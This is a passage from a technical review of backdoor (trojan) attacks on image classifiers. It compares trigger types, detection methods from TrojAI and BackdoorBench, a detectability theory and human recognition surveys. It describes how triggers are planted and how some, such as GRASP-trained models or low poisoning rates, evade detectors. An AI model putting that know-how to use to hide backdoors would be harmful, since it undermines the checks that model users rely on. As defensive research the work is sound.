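| Open Images, no trojan | 79% | 0% |
| Open Images, trojan, classes that rarely appear together | 72% | 68% |
| Open Images, trojan, classes chosen without this condition | 58% | 63% |
| ImageNet, no trojan | 81% | 0% |
| ImageNet, trojan, classes that rarely appear together | 70% | 58% |
| ImageNet, trojan, classes chosen without this condition | 59% | 71% |

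Wenger and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as small, but it is 7 points on Open Images and 11 on ImageNet, compared with 0.7 for the yellow square on stop signs. A customer who knew what accuracy to expect would probably notice. Choosing classes that rarely appear together improved both clean accuracy and the attack success rate on Open Images. On ImageNet it raised clean accuracy but lowered attack success from 71% to 58%, although these rates varied a lot between runs.

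The success rate also depends on the network's architecture. For jeans in Open Images, it ranged from 61% to 75% across four architectures.

Wenger and colleagues then tried five defences on models trained with six of the triggers:

- Neural Cleanse searches for a small input change that forces each label in turn. It identified the target label in 16% of the models.
- STRIP disturbs an input heavily and checks whether the prediction survives. It caught 4.0% of the poisoned images.
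- Activation clustering looks for unusual groups in the network's internal activity, and caught 9.7%.
- Spectral signatures also examines internal activity, and caught 65.0%.
- SentiNet works from a map of the parts of the picture that most influenced the prediction, and caught 56.9%, with wide variation between datasets.

The result for spectral signatures looks good, but when Wenger and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained, the attack success rate fell by only 4% on average. If a fifth of the training data is poisoned, a filter that catches 65% of it still leaves about 8% of the remaining images poisoned, even if it removes no clean ones, and that may be enough for the attack to work. SentiNet's approach suits these triggers because it does not require the object to look the same every time. If a network mislabels a horse because the rider is wearing jeans, the map should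 highlight the jeans.

### Why natural objects make weaker triggers

The natural objects in these experiments worked less reliably than most patches, partly because their appearance varies. A pasted square has the same pixels in every picture, while jeans can be blue or black, close or distant, or half hidden. In the earlier, hand-made dataset that Wenger and colleagues use for comparison, the trigger was a bright sticker that looked much the same each time, and it worked 84% of the time at the same poisoning rate. Some of the gap may be due to that dataset's pictures, which showed simple household objects.

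Object detectors also make mistakes. ImageNet normally has one label per picture, so Wenger and colleagues used another network to label the other objects. They compared its output with their own labels for 20 pictures and chose a confidence threshold that gave 14 false detections and 16 missed objects. Their ImageNet pictures average about three objects each, so 20 would contain about 60, which makes this error rate high. Both kinds of error weaken the association that the tester is trying to plant, because a false detection puts the target label on a picture without the trigger, and a missed object leaves a triggered picture with its correct label.

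An ImageNet classifier already associates forks with food, and training has to work against this association to make a fork trigger the label "cicada". This may partly explain why natural objects worked less than half the time in Casper and colleagues' test. In Wenger and colleagues' test, however, earlier training presumably made the trojan easier to plant. Jeans, fences and doormats are not among the final network's ten classes, but they are ImageNet classes, so the network had already learned to recognise them before the poisoning started.

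A network trained with jeans as the trigger may have learned to detect people, or legs, because nearly all photos of jeans show someone wearing them. Dropping "man" and "human hand" from the list of triggers doesn't rule this out, and neither does a high success rate, because the test pictures contain people too. A tester would need pictures of guitarists in other trousers. Wheels are a stranger choice of trigger, since the classes to poison include wheelchairs, skateboards and ambulances. A picture of a wheelchair "without a wheel" is presumably one where the wheels are out of view or unlabelled, so the network could learn something about the camera angle instead.

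### Inserting realistic objects with an image editor

Generative models offer a compromise between pasting a patch and searching for photographs. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) used MGIE, a model that edits pictures according to written instructions, to add black sunglasses to photographs of faces. They sometimes also gave it a rough outline of the area to change. MGIE fits the glasses to the angle and lighting of the face and leaves most of the picture unchanged. Herath and colleagues manually discarded bad results, such as images with distorted faces or inconsistent lighting.

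Herath and colleagues used sunglasses as the trigger in a hair-colour classifier. In a road-sign classifier, they used a small blue cap symbol above a stop sign, which is less plausible as a natural part of the scene. They carried out both attacks in federated learning and report high success rates under several methods of combining the participants' updates, including some designed to reject malicious ones.

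Editing is useful to a tester mainly because each edited picture has an unedited original. Herath and colleagues trained on some of these pairs, with the correct label on the original and the target label on the edited version. The person, pose and background are the same in both pictures, so the network can't use them to tell the two apart. Found photographs of people wearing jeans have no matching version without the jeans. Editing also lets the tester choose how many pictures contain the trigger and which classes they belong to.

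The method also has drawbacks. Herath and colleagues point out that an attacker can't optimise the sunglasses as they can the pixels of a patch, and that realistic triggers are more sensitive to pose, lighting and cropping. The editor may also leave faint traces in every picture it edits, and a network could learn these traces instead of the sunglasses. Testing on new faces, as Herath and colleagues did, would not reveal this if the same editor had added the sunglasses. A tester could check with real photographs of people wearing sunglasses. To prevent the problem, the tester could use the editor to add something else, such as a hat, to other training pictures and keep their correct labels.

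## Measuring how well automated detectors find each trigger type

A trojan detector is a program that examines a trained model and estimates how likely the model is to contain a trojan. Researchers test detectors on collections of clean and trojaned models. So far, these tests haven't produced a stable ranking of triggers from easy to hard to detect, because a trigger that one detector misses can be easy for another to find.

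Photo-filter triggers were harder to detect than coloured shapes in one study and easier in another. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) tested a detector that uses only a network's weights on 676 image classifiers from the TrojAI programme. Some of the trojaned models had a small coloured shape as the trigger, and others had a filter over the whole image. At settings that wrongly flagged about 9% of the clean models, the detector missed 1.0% of the models with shapes and 16.3% of those with filters. (These rates come from the paper's table. Its text gives 2% for filters, which doesn't fit the other entries in the table.) But when Reese and colleagues analysed a later TrojAI round, with different models and detectors, whole-image filters were easier to find than shapes.

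The difference makes more sense once we know what each kind of detector assumes about the trigger.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspected response to the input change that causes it. Neural Cleanse, an early version, describes that change with a mask and a pattern, as in the equation for patch triggers. For each label, it searches for the smallest mask that makes the network assign that label to ordinary images. The search would usually have to change much of the picture to make a clean road-sign network answer "speed limit", but a small yellow square is enough for the network that Gu and colleagues poisoned. A label that needs a much smaller change than the others is therefore suspicious.

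The method assumes that one small, fixed change works on many images, and several triggers break this assumption:

- A filter changes the whole image, so its mask is large. The change also depends on the pixels underneath, as Fields and colleagues point out, so no single pattern describes it.
- A warp moves pixels around and has no pattern to find.
- An input-specific trigger has a different pattern for every image.
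- A class-conditional trigger works on only one class, so a search that averages over all classes can miss it. Searching every pair of source and target classes takes longer. With 20 classes there are 380 pairs, compared with 20 labels.

Some later methods save time or improve the search while keeping the assumption. K-Arm, which Reese and colleagues describe, concentrates its search on the labels whose masks are shrinking fastest. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two methods that examine every label fully. It can't drop the labels that start badly, because in one TrojAI model the true target label needed a larger change than many others until the fifth round of the search. TopoTrigger favours changes that form a few connected pieces, which helps it find patches but would presumably make it worse at finding a trigger scattered across the image.

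Other methods make different assumptions about the trigger. FeatureRE searches for a regularity in the network's internal activity as well as in the image, so it can find some triggers that change an image's style. UNICORN learns a transformation of the image along with the mask and pattern. Across eight attacks, the triggers it recovered worked 95.60% of the time on average. This figure doesn't measure how often the method raises false alarms on clean networks.

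A trojan's designer can also defeat trigger inversion with an ordinary trigger. Inversion searches for the trigger by following gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. A training technique called GRASP alters how the output varies around triggered images, so the gradients no longer lead the search to the trigger. Reese and colleagues report that GRASP evades gradient-based inversion without making the trojan less effective against other defences. The same patch can therefore be easy or hard to find, depending on how the designer trained the model.

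### Filtering the training data

Someone who has the training data can look for the poisoned examples. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, two of the defences that Wenger and colleagues tried on natural-object triggers, assume that poisoned images produce different activity inside the model from genuine images with the same label. Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* that newer attacks are designed to reduce this difference.

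Another filter, scaled prediction consistency, multiplies the brightness of an image and checks whether the prediction changes. For a model f and an image x, the score is the share of the multipliers n = 2, 3, …, 12 for which f(n·x) = f(x). A poisoned image should score close to 1, because the model associates the trigger with the target label so strongly that brightening the image doesn't change the prediction. The prediction for a clean image should usually change for at least one multiplier.

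This assumes that brightening leaves the trigger intact, but brightening can erase it because pixel values cannot exceed a maximum. Suppose the maximum is 1, and two neighbouring pixels have values of 0.3 and 0.4 that differ only because of a faint trigger pattern. Multiplying by 4 gives 1.2 and 1.6, but the program cuts both back to 1, so the difference disappears. In Pal and colleagues' example, a blended trigger had practically vanished at seven times the original brightness.

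Pal and colleagues found that poisoned images with a BadNets patch scored higher on average than clean ones, although both groups varied a lot. With the blended trigger, the scores of poisoned and clean images were indistinguishable. The filter can also wrongly flag clean pictures of dark objects, which keep their shape when brightened.

Their own version first subtracts a small constant from the image, to keep the trigger from reaching the maximum so quickly. It also applies an optimised mask that keeps the part of the picture where the trigger has its effect. They report that it often identifies poisoned images better than earlier methods do. But it uses one mask for the whole dataset, so it probably suits triggers that appear in the same place each time, unlike jeans, which can appear almost anywhere in a photograph.

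A customer who receives only the finished model cannot use any of these filters, so TrojAI concentrated on detectors that examine models after training.

### Examining the weights

Fields and colleagues' detector looks for a trace that training should leave in the last layer of a network. This layer has one row of weights for each class. It multiplies the row by the features that the earlier layers have computed, and the sum is the score for that class. In training, the row Wᵢ for class i changes as follows:

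Wᵢ ← Wᵢ + η(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)z

Here z is the list of features, η is the learning rate, and ŷᵢ is the probability that the network currently assigns to class i. The value yᵢ is 1 if the image has label i and 0 otherwise, so the bracket is positive only for images with that label. In most common networks, the features in z are never negative. Each row therefore increases with the features of its own class and decreases with those of the other classes.

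The target class of a universal trigger is an exception. Triggered images from every class have its label, so its row goes up with the features of every class and should end with an unusually high average weight. The detector measures the gap with a standard test for a single outlier:

Q = (w₁ − w₂) / (w₁ − wₘᵢₙ)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the highest and second-highest row averages, and wₘᵢₙ is the lowest. If these are 5, 2 and 1, then Q = 3/4. For a network with eight classes, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90% confidence.

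This detector makes no assumption about the trigger's size or shape, but it needs the trigger to work on many classes. If the trigger works only on stop signs, the target row gains features from only one extra class. The argument also requires the original object's features to remain in the triggered image. A small patch leaves most of them unchanged, but a filter alters them all, which may partly explain why the detector missed more filters.

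Other weight-based detectors learn the trace from examples. Their designers train a classifier to tell clean models from trojaned ones. Reese and colleagues describe one version that puts all of a network's weights into a single list and uses logistic regression, which adds up the weights with learned multipliers and converts the sum to a probability. Because a network may have millions of weights, this detector first selects the 25 most informative arrays of weights and then 1,000 weights within them. It also subtracts the weights of a reference model. If the reference is the network from which training started, the difference is the change that training made.

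Such a detector doesn't need to find the trigger, so a filter poses no special problem for it. In one experiment, the designers trained 400 small clothing classifiers, using a checkerboard and a watermark as triggers. A detector trained on models with one trigger and tested on models with the other reached an ROC-AUC of up to 0.99. (ROC-AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random trojaned model higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.) But both triggers were artificial patterns, so the result doesn't show that the same detector would recognise a model that responds to jeans.

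The method assumes instead that the example models resemble the suspect one. Two networks trained from different random starting points can do the same job with their neurons in a different order, so a given position in the list of weights means something different in each. On digit-reading networks trained from random starts, logistic regression got an ROC-AUC of only 0.54. Sorting the weights in each array by size removed the dependence on order and raised the ROC-AUC to 0.87. But sorting discards the weights' positions, which were informative for one architecture in a TrojAI round. There, sorting lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

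### A standard collection of attacks

Researchers who propose a new attack or defence often compare it with only a few earlier ones, under settings that differ from paper to paper. Wu and colleagues built BackdoorBench to compare attacks and defences under common settings. The 2024 edition includes 20 attacks and 32 defences, which they ran with five poisoning rates, four architectures and four datasets. They evaluated 11,492 of the 51,200 possible combinations of attack, defence and setting, which is less than a quarter.

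Most of the defences in BackdoorBench repair a model or clean its training data. A low attack success rate after such a repair is not evidence that anyone could have detected the trojan beforehand, so ease of removal and ease of detection need separate measurements.

Wu and colleagues classify the triggers by whether they are visible, whether they cover part or all of the image, and whether they stay the same across images. All 12 invisible triggers in their list cover the whole image, while seven of the eight visible ones cover only part of it. If a defence did badly on the invisible triggers, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was their faintness or their coverage.

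They also count the blended, striped and reflection triggers as invisible, although people spotted nearly all of these in Nguyen and Tran's test.

All 20 attacks add something to an image or transform it, rather than only relabelling unedited photographs that already contain the trigger. A detector could therefore do well on the whole collection without being tested on natural-feature triggers.

### Polygons and filters in TrojAI

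TrojAI compared detectors by having competing teams submit programs, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran on hidden collections of clean and trojaned models. The early image classifiers sorted traffic signs that the test team had pasted onto street scenes.

The programme used two main kinds of image trigger. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes the polygon trigger as a shape of a randomly chosen colour, placed at one location in the image. The other kind, which the programme called an Instagram trigger, applies a photo filter such as a sepia tone. Reese and colleagues note that whole-image filters are a challenge for any method that looks for a compact patch.

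The compact search fails because it represents a filter as a mask and a colour for every pixel, although a filter can be much simpler to describe as a colour change. A rule that shifts each of the three colour values by a fixed amount has only three numbers, so a program that searches over colour changes has far less to find. Reese and colleagues confirm that inversion can be adapted to filters. Teams could also avoid the search by training a classifier on the weights of example models.

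Detectors that use the same method can get different results. In the February 2021 round, three teams used trigger inversion on the same task and got ROC-AUCs of 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61.

The clearest evidence about trigger types comes from the September 2022 round. The test team balanced the properties of the 216 test models more carefully in this round to see which properties affected detection. The analysis covered 96 detectors from six teams, and every detector had met a minimum standard of performance. Reese and colleagues fitted decision trees that predicted from a model's properties whether a detector would judge it correctly, then measured how much each property contributed to the predictions.

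Detection accuracy on trojaned models dropped by more than 20% when the models had no filter trigger. Filters that covered only part of the image were hard to find, as polygons were. How much of the image the trigger changed therefore seems to have mattered more than whether it was a filter or a shape. Reese and colleagues suggest that changing the whole image may be a poor way to evade detection.

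That conclusion may be too general. The analysis excludes detectors that failed the minimum standard, and one team supplied 32 of the 96 detectors, so its methods strongly influence the average. At least two of the six teams worked on weight analysis, which a large visible change does not hinder. Later TrojAI models also tended to start from pretrained networks, which makes weight analysis easier because planting the trojan then moves the weights only slightly from a common starting point. The polygons could have been the easier trigger for another set of detectors, as they were for Fields and colleagues.

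The better method can change from one set of models to the next, as results from three TrojAI rounds show. The table compares the ROC-AUC of the logistic regression on weights with the best trigger-inversion result that Reese and colleagues list. Two of these rounds used object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it.

| Round | Logistic regression on weights | Trigger inversion |
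|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

The figures may not all come from the same test models, but the difference in the last round is too large for that to matter much. The February 2023 round mixed several datasets and architectures, so the example models were less useful for judging the suspect one. ODSCAN, the successful inversion method, searched only for polygons, which suited the task because most trojans in object detectors use patches. Sticking a patch on a real object is easier than putting a filter over a whole street.

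### Triggers that seldom work

Most TrojAI models had to pass a test of whether their trigger worked to enter a round. Natural-object triggers often work less than half the time, so detection rates for strong triggers may not apply to them. Reese and colleagues studied whether those rates apply to weak triggers, but only in language models. They used models that the institute had trained but left out because their triggers were too weak.

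The first set of models answered questions about a passage of text. An F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, measured how closely their answers matched the planted ones. Models in the official round scored above 0.75 on text with the trigger. None of the models with weaker trojans scored above 0.6, and most scored between about 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors did almost as well on the models with weaker trojans as on the official ones, with a median fall in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05. Perhaps the attempt to plant a trojan leaves traces in a model even when the trigger rarely works.

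The results were different for the second set, which consisted of larger, general-purpose language models. Four detectors had perfect scores on the official models, whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time. On models whose triggers fell below that level, the same detectors varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. This comparison used only 12 weaker models, and a model could count as weaker even if its trigger worked 90% of the time.

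Weak triggers are therefore not always harder to find. We can't tell from either experiment how well a detector would do on an image classifier in which a fork produces the answer "cicada" 30.8% of the time.

### A theory of how detectable a trojan is

A team at Indiana University, whose work Reese and colleagues include, tried to describe how detectable a trojan is without reference to a particular detector. Their theory compares the ordinary probability distribution over images and their labels with the one that a trojaned model has in effect learned. The closer the two distributions are, the harder the trojan should be to detect.

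The theory measures how close the trojaned and ordinary distributions are by their total variation distance, d. This is the sum of the differences in probability over every image-label pair that is more probable in the trojaned distribution. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Let A be the function that adds the trigger to an image, and let B be the set of images on which adding the trigger produces the target label. A(B) is then the set of triggered versions. Four quantities control the distance:

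- Pr(B) is the probability that an ordinary image belongs to B.
- κ = Pr(B) / Pr(A(B)) compares the frequency of those images with the frequency of their triggered versions in ordinary data. It is very large for a trigger that almost never occurs naturally.
- β is the weight given to triggered images in the trojaned distribution, relative to Pr(B). Raising the poisoning rate would normally raise it.
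- Δ measures how much the two distributions differ within the triggered images. It is 0 if the same images have the same labels in the same proportions, and 1 if there is no overlap.

A further term, Z = 1 − Pr(A(B)) + β·Pr(B), makes the probabilities in the trojaned distribution add up to 1. If κβ is at least 1, meaning that triggered images are at least as common in the trojaned distribution as in ordinary data, the theorem gives these limits:

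(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ) · Pr(B) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z) · Pr(B)

For example, let Pr(B) = 0.1 and β = 0.1. Suppose first that the trigger is an odd sticker that appears in ordinary pictures with probability 0.0001, and that ordinary pictures with the sticker never have the target label, so Δ = 1. Then κ = 1,000 and Z = 1 − 0.0001 + 0.01 = 1.0099. The two limits are equal, and the distance is 0.01/1.0099, or about 0.0099.

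Now suppose the trigger is a common object that an image editor adds to pictures. The object already appears in ordinary pictures with probability 0.01, so κ = 10 and Z = 1. Let Δ = 0.4, which would be the value if 60% of the ordinary pictures with this object already had the target label and the pictures were otherwise alike. The lower limit is (0.1 − 0.6/10) × 0.1 = 0.004, and the upper limit is 0.010.

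Pictures with the object have a total probability of 0.01 in both distributions, and the distributions differ over 0.4 of that, so the distance is exactly 0.004. This is less than half the distance for the sticker.

However, the object is closer to ordinary data here only because it already tends to appear with the target label. If ordinary pictures with the object never had that label, Δ would be 1 and the distance would be 0.010, slightly more than for the sticker. Forks were not associated with cicadas before Casper and colleagues relabelled the photographs, so according to this theory, using an everyday object as the trigger would not by itself make such a trojan harder to detect.

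The true distance can also fall below the theorem's lower limit. This can happen when an object occurs naturally in only some of the settings where the tester plants it and planted examples outnumber natural ones, because the two distributions can then overlap more than the formula assumes.

The Indiana team considers two ways real trojans can depart from this model. Slightly altered triggers can also work, which in effect enlarges the set B and raises Pr(B). The trojan can also change some answers on images without the trigger, which raises β. Both increase the distance, so a trojan should be harder to detect if it responds to a narrower range of triggers and has few side effects. WaNet, for example, narrows the response by training on disturbed warps.

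The theory doesn't explain the TrojAI results for polygons and filters. If neither trigger occurs in the ordinary training images, and both work on the same images at the same poisoning rate, their distances are almost equal. Any difference in detection must then come from the detectors or from properties of the models that the theory leaves out.

It also assumes that a trigger-adding function A exists. No such function exists for relabelled photographs of people in jeans, because nobody added the jeans, so the set B and the ratio κ have no clear meaning. An image editor that adds jeans could serve as a version of A, but the result would be measured on edited pictures and might not apply to the relabelled photographs.

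### Making a fair comparison

To test whether one trigger is harder to detect than another, a tester needs models that differ in the trigger and as little else as possible. Architecture, clean accuracy, poisoning rate and attack success rate need particular attention.

The choice of architecture can matter more than the choice of trigger. In the September 2022 round, one team's detectors classified 95% of ResNet-50 models correctly, but only 67% of MobileNet v2 models. Another team's detectors got 83% and 84% right on the same two architectures. If most polygon triggers had been in MobileNet models and most filter triggers in ResNet models, the first team would have seen a large difference between trigger types that was due to architecture. The number of classes should also match across trigger types, because average detection accuracy in that round was 76% for models with fewer than 15 classes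 and 87% for models with more.

Clean accuracy should be the same across triggers and between trojaned and clean models. The natural-object trojans that Wenger and colleagues planted lowered accuracy by 7 to 11 points, so a detector could score well on those models by flagging the least accurate ones. Raising accuracy everywhere doesn't solve the problem, because its effect on detection isn't consistent. In February 2021, the detectors performed poorly on models that had low accuracy on triggered images, while in September 2022 they did slightly worse on models with high accuracy.

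The poisoning rate affects how strong a trace the trojan leaves. In Fields and colleagues' test, models with more poisoned data tended to have higher Q values, with a correlation of 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters. A low poisoning rate may therefore do more to hide a filter than a polygon, at least from this detector. Reese and colleagues also found that the share of images with the trigger changed detection accuracy by 8.4 points on average in February 2021. However, they contradict themselves about the direction. In their discussion, they describe triggers that appear in more of the data as harder to detect, but in their conclusion they list lower shares as harder.

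Matching the attack success rate as well is awkward because some triggers are easier to learn than others. At the same poisoning rate, a bright patch might work 95% of the time and a fork 35%. Poisoning fewer images with the patch would lower its success rate, but then the poisoning rates would differ. The tester could instead keep the poisoning rate fixed and make the patch smaller or fainter until it works about as often as the fork, but the weakened patch would no longer be quite the trigger the tester set out to study.

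It is more informative to train models with each trigger at several strengths and poisoning rates, using many random starts for each combination. The tester can then compare detection among models with the same attack success rate, and see separately how detection changes with the poisoning rate. Each collection also needs clean models with the same architecture and accuracy, including some trained on correctly labeled pictures that contain the trigger. Otherwise, a detector could succeed just by detecting that a network has seen the polygon or filter before. The tester should report each detector's results separately, at the same false-alarm rate, because an average over detectors depends on how many of each kind were entered.

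## Measuring how well people recognise each trigger type

When a detector flags a model as probably containing a trojan, the engineer still doesn't know what triggers it. An engineer who knows that the trigger is a green star, for example, can search the training data for green stars. Casper and colleagues therefore measured whether people could recognise a trigger from pictures that a tool generated by examining the model.

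Nguyen and Tran's participants looked at the triggered images, while these participants never saw one. The difference matters because a trigger that is obvious to the eye, such as repainting a photograph to look like jellybeans, can still be hard to reconstruct.

### Twelve trojans in one network

Casper and colleagues planted all their trojans in a single network, a common image classifier that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

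| Type | Triggers | Poisoned images per trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 1 in 3,000 | 92.0% to 98.0% |
| Style | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 1 in 3,000 | 82.0% to 100% |
| Natural feature | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | About 1 in 1,500 | 30.8% to 42.8% |

Each patch covers about 8% of the image, at a random position. Casper and colleagues varied the patch's colours and added noise. They also blurred its edges so that the network would not learn to detect it by its sharp edges. The style triggers give the whole photograph the texture of another picture. The planted labels are random. For example, the smiley emoji triggers the label "bullfrog" and elephant skin triggers "ice cream".

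Half of the patch and style triggers are class-conditional. For example, the green star makes the model predict "orangutan" only on pictures of wallets. All four natural-feature triggers are universal, which makes the types harder to compare.

The natural-feature triggers were much weaker than the others, although they had about twice as many poisoned images. In an earlier version of the paper, Casper and colleagues write that all but one of the natural-feature triggers fooled the network on at least 40% of images, but in the final version only the donut does. The reported loss of clean accuracy rose from less than 2 percentage points to 2.9. Casper and colleagues may have retrained the network or measured it on different images. The final figures are better to use because they include a separate rate for each trigger, and a later report on the same network gives the same rates.

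### Turning a network into pictures

Casper and colleagues compared nine tools. Each one searches for pictures that make the network give the planted label, but the tools differ in what kind of picture they can produce:

- TABOR is a trigger-inversion method that builds on Neural Cleanse and adds penalties on the size of the trigger. For the style triggers, Casper and colleagues gave it a mask that covers the whole image.
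- Feature visualisation alters a picture until a chosen neuron responds as strongly as possible. They tried it on the output neuron for the planted label and on inner neurons that raise that output. For each choice, they represented the picture either as a sum of waves or as the output of a small pattern-generating network, which makes four tools.
- The adversarial patch tool searches for a sticker directly, as Brown and colleagues did for the toaster.
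- Two tools make patches with an image generator, a network trained to produce realistic pictures. One adjusts the generator's internal activity to get a single patch, and the other retrains the generator to get a whole range of them.
- SNAFUE starts from such generated patches and looks for real photographs that produce similar activity in the network. It has 265,457 candidates. It tests the 300 closest matches by pasting them into other pictures, then keeps the ten that work best.

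The tools had a large advantage over an engineer inspecting a suspect model, because they were given the label that the trigger was planted to produce. For class-conditional triggers, they were also given the source class. An engineer would have to examine all 1,000 labels, or nearly a million pairs of source and target classes if the trigger were class-conditional.

Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the network's answer. These tools need a picture that already contains the trigger. Even then, only one consistently located a patch better than a simple edge detector. The test used only patches, and it would make little sense for style triggers, which cover the whole picture and so have no location to highlight.

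### The survey

For each tool, 100 people answered one question about each trojan. They saw ten of the tool's pictures and chose which of eight options the pictures resembled. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine tools together. Nobody took more than one survey, and Casper and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who failed an attention check.

They report a score for each trigger. Averaging the four scores within each type gives these percentages of correct answers:

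| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 |
| Inner neurons, waves | 11 | 18 | 7 |
| Output neuron, waves | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| Inner neurons, pattern network | 29 | 10 | 33 |
| Output neuron, pattern network | 62 | 6 | 45 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 |
| Generator, adjusted activity | 51 | 12 | 80 |
| Generator, retrained | 42 | 13 | 71 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 |
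| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 |

Random guessing is right 12.5% of the time. Style triggers score an average of 14% across the nine tools, compared with 33% for patches and 40% for natural features. When people saw all the pictures, they recognised the fork 88% of the time and elephant skin 4%. Yet the elephant skin trigger worked in every test image, while the fork worked in fewer than a third.

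### How far to trust the scores

If 100 people guess at random, the standard error of a score is √(0.125 × 0.875 / 100), or about 3.3 percentage points, so nearly all scores should fall between 5% and 20%.

The 36 style scores, one for each combination of tool and style, don't follow this pattern. Fourteen are 4% or lower, twelve are 21% or higher, and only ten are in the range that random guessing would produce. The average is close to chance only because the very low and very high scores nearly cancel out. People were evidently choosing options that the pictures resembled, which raised some scores and lowered others.

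Casper and colleagues suspect that this happened with TABOR, which has the highest average for styles. Its pictures look essentially like random noise, yet 45% of people chose jellybeans, perhaps because speckled noise looks more like jellybeans than like the other options. A better baseline than 12.5% would be people's score on the same options when the tool has examined a clean network. If they still choose jellybeans 45% of the time, the tool has revealed nothing about the trojan.

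The small number of triggers limits the precision of these results more than the number of people surveyed. The first of the two generator tools scored 62%, 93%, 37% and 10% on the four patches, an average of 51% with a standard deviation of about 35 points. Dividing by √4 gives a standard error of about 18 points when the average is used as an estimate for patches in general. Sampling only 100 people accounts for an error of at most about 2.5 points in this average, if each person's answers are independent. Surveying 10,000 people would nearly eliminate that sampling error but leave the 18-point standard error almost unchanged. A 95% confidence interval for this tool would cover practically the whole scale from 0 to 100%.

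Four triggers per type are still enough to show that these styles were unusually hard. When people saw the pictures from all nine tools, the four styles got the four lowest scores of the twelve triggers. If the type made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 495.

The evidence that natural features are easier to recognise than patches is much weaker. With all nine tools together, people recognised the donut, a natural feature, 45% of the time, less often than three of the four patches. The two class-conditional patches also lower the patch average. Across the nine tools used separately, people recognised those two 24% of the time and the two universal patches 43% of the time. The natural features, all universal, averaged 40%, so there is no clear difference between them and the universal patches. The two universal styles averaged only 16%.

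### Four secret objects

Casper and colleagues had also planted four natural-feature triggers that they kept secret. These became part of a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe the entries and reveal the triggers. (CNN stands for convolutional neural network, the kind of image classifier they used.)

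One challenge was to beat the earlier record on the 12 known trojans, a score of 49% from all nine tools together. The other was to name the secret triggers by any means. Five entries tried:

| Secret trigger | Planted label | Attack success rate | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | 5 of 5 |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | 3 of 5 |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | 4 of 5 |
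| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | 3 of 5 |

The entrants' task was harder than the survey in that they had no list of options, but they knew the triggers were natural objects, and they were specialists using their own tools. The chair trigger worked in fewer than a fifth of test images, yet four of the five entries found it, so a weak trigger can be quite recognisable.

One of the wrong guesses for "punching bag" was boxing gloves. These probably appear with punching bags in ImageNet, so the tool may have found a natural association that was not in the answer key. The two wrong guesses for "drum" were a barrel and a basket, which look rather like drums.

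The four new methods all include some way to keep these ordinary features from hiding the trojan:

- Tagade and Rumbelow optimise the pixels of an image directly and reward variety among the results. They stopped simply maximising the score for the label, because this favoured its strong natural features over subtler ones such as trojans.
- Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, measures how sensitive a label is to a concept described in words. It converts the word into a direction in the network's internal activity, then calculates how much the score for the label would change along that direction. To isolate trojans, Nicolson compares the results with those from an untampered ImageNet network and keeps the concepts that matter much more to the trojaned one.
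- Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon generate a patch while penalising resemblance to the target class. They then caption it and use an image generator to make it more realistic. Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024) includes the caption "there are three donuts in a bag on a table" for the donut trigger.
- Yun and colleagues refined the retrained-generator tool. They also penalise patches that resemble the target class, and they use differences between the trojaned and untampered networks to select the best ones.

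Nicolson and Yun's team each identified all four secret objects, although Yun's team called the potted plant a flowerpot. Yun's entry also set a new record on the original 12 trojans, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*.

Comparing a network with an untampered one is an effective way to find a planted trigger, but it could hide a natural flaw. If both networks associate forks with food, the comparison won't reveal the association. Success on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that TextCAVs, used in this way, would find a spurious correlation that most ImageNet classifiers share. The comparison also requires an untampered network, which a customer with a suspect model may not have.

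Casper and colleagues conclude from the two studies that patch and natural-feature trojans are discoverable, while style trojans "remain elusive". "Discoverable" here means that at least one tool worked for each trigger, but an engineer who doesn't already know the trigger can't tell which tool that is. For the strawberry patch, 69% of people got the right answer with pictures from the retrained generator, but only 1% did with pictures made by visualising the output neuron with a pattern network. With the pictures from all nine tools, 35% got it right.

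The lack of progress on styles came even though *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* had asked for methods suited to them. The competition reused the original network and its four styles, and nobody appears to have repeated the survey with other styles or networks since. The result could therefore still depend on these particular textures or on a single training run.

### Why the strongest triggers were hard to recognise

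The attack success rate and the recognition score measure different things. The varied appearance of real forks lowers the success rate, but the tools avoid this problem by searching for the picture the network responds to most strongly. This would explain how a weak natural-feature trigger can be easy to recognise, but not why the strong style triggers are so hard to recognise.

One possible reason for the low scores on styles is that four of the nine tools (the adversarial patch, the two generator tools and SNAFUE) produce only local patches, while a style covers the whole image. These four averaged 13% on styles. But using the whole image is not enough to do well on styles, since the four feature-visualisation tools do this and averaged 12%. One of them got 62% on patches and 45% on natural features, but only 6% on styles.

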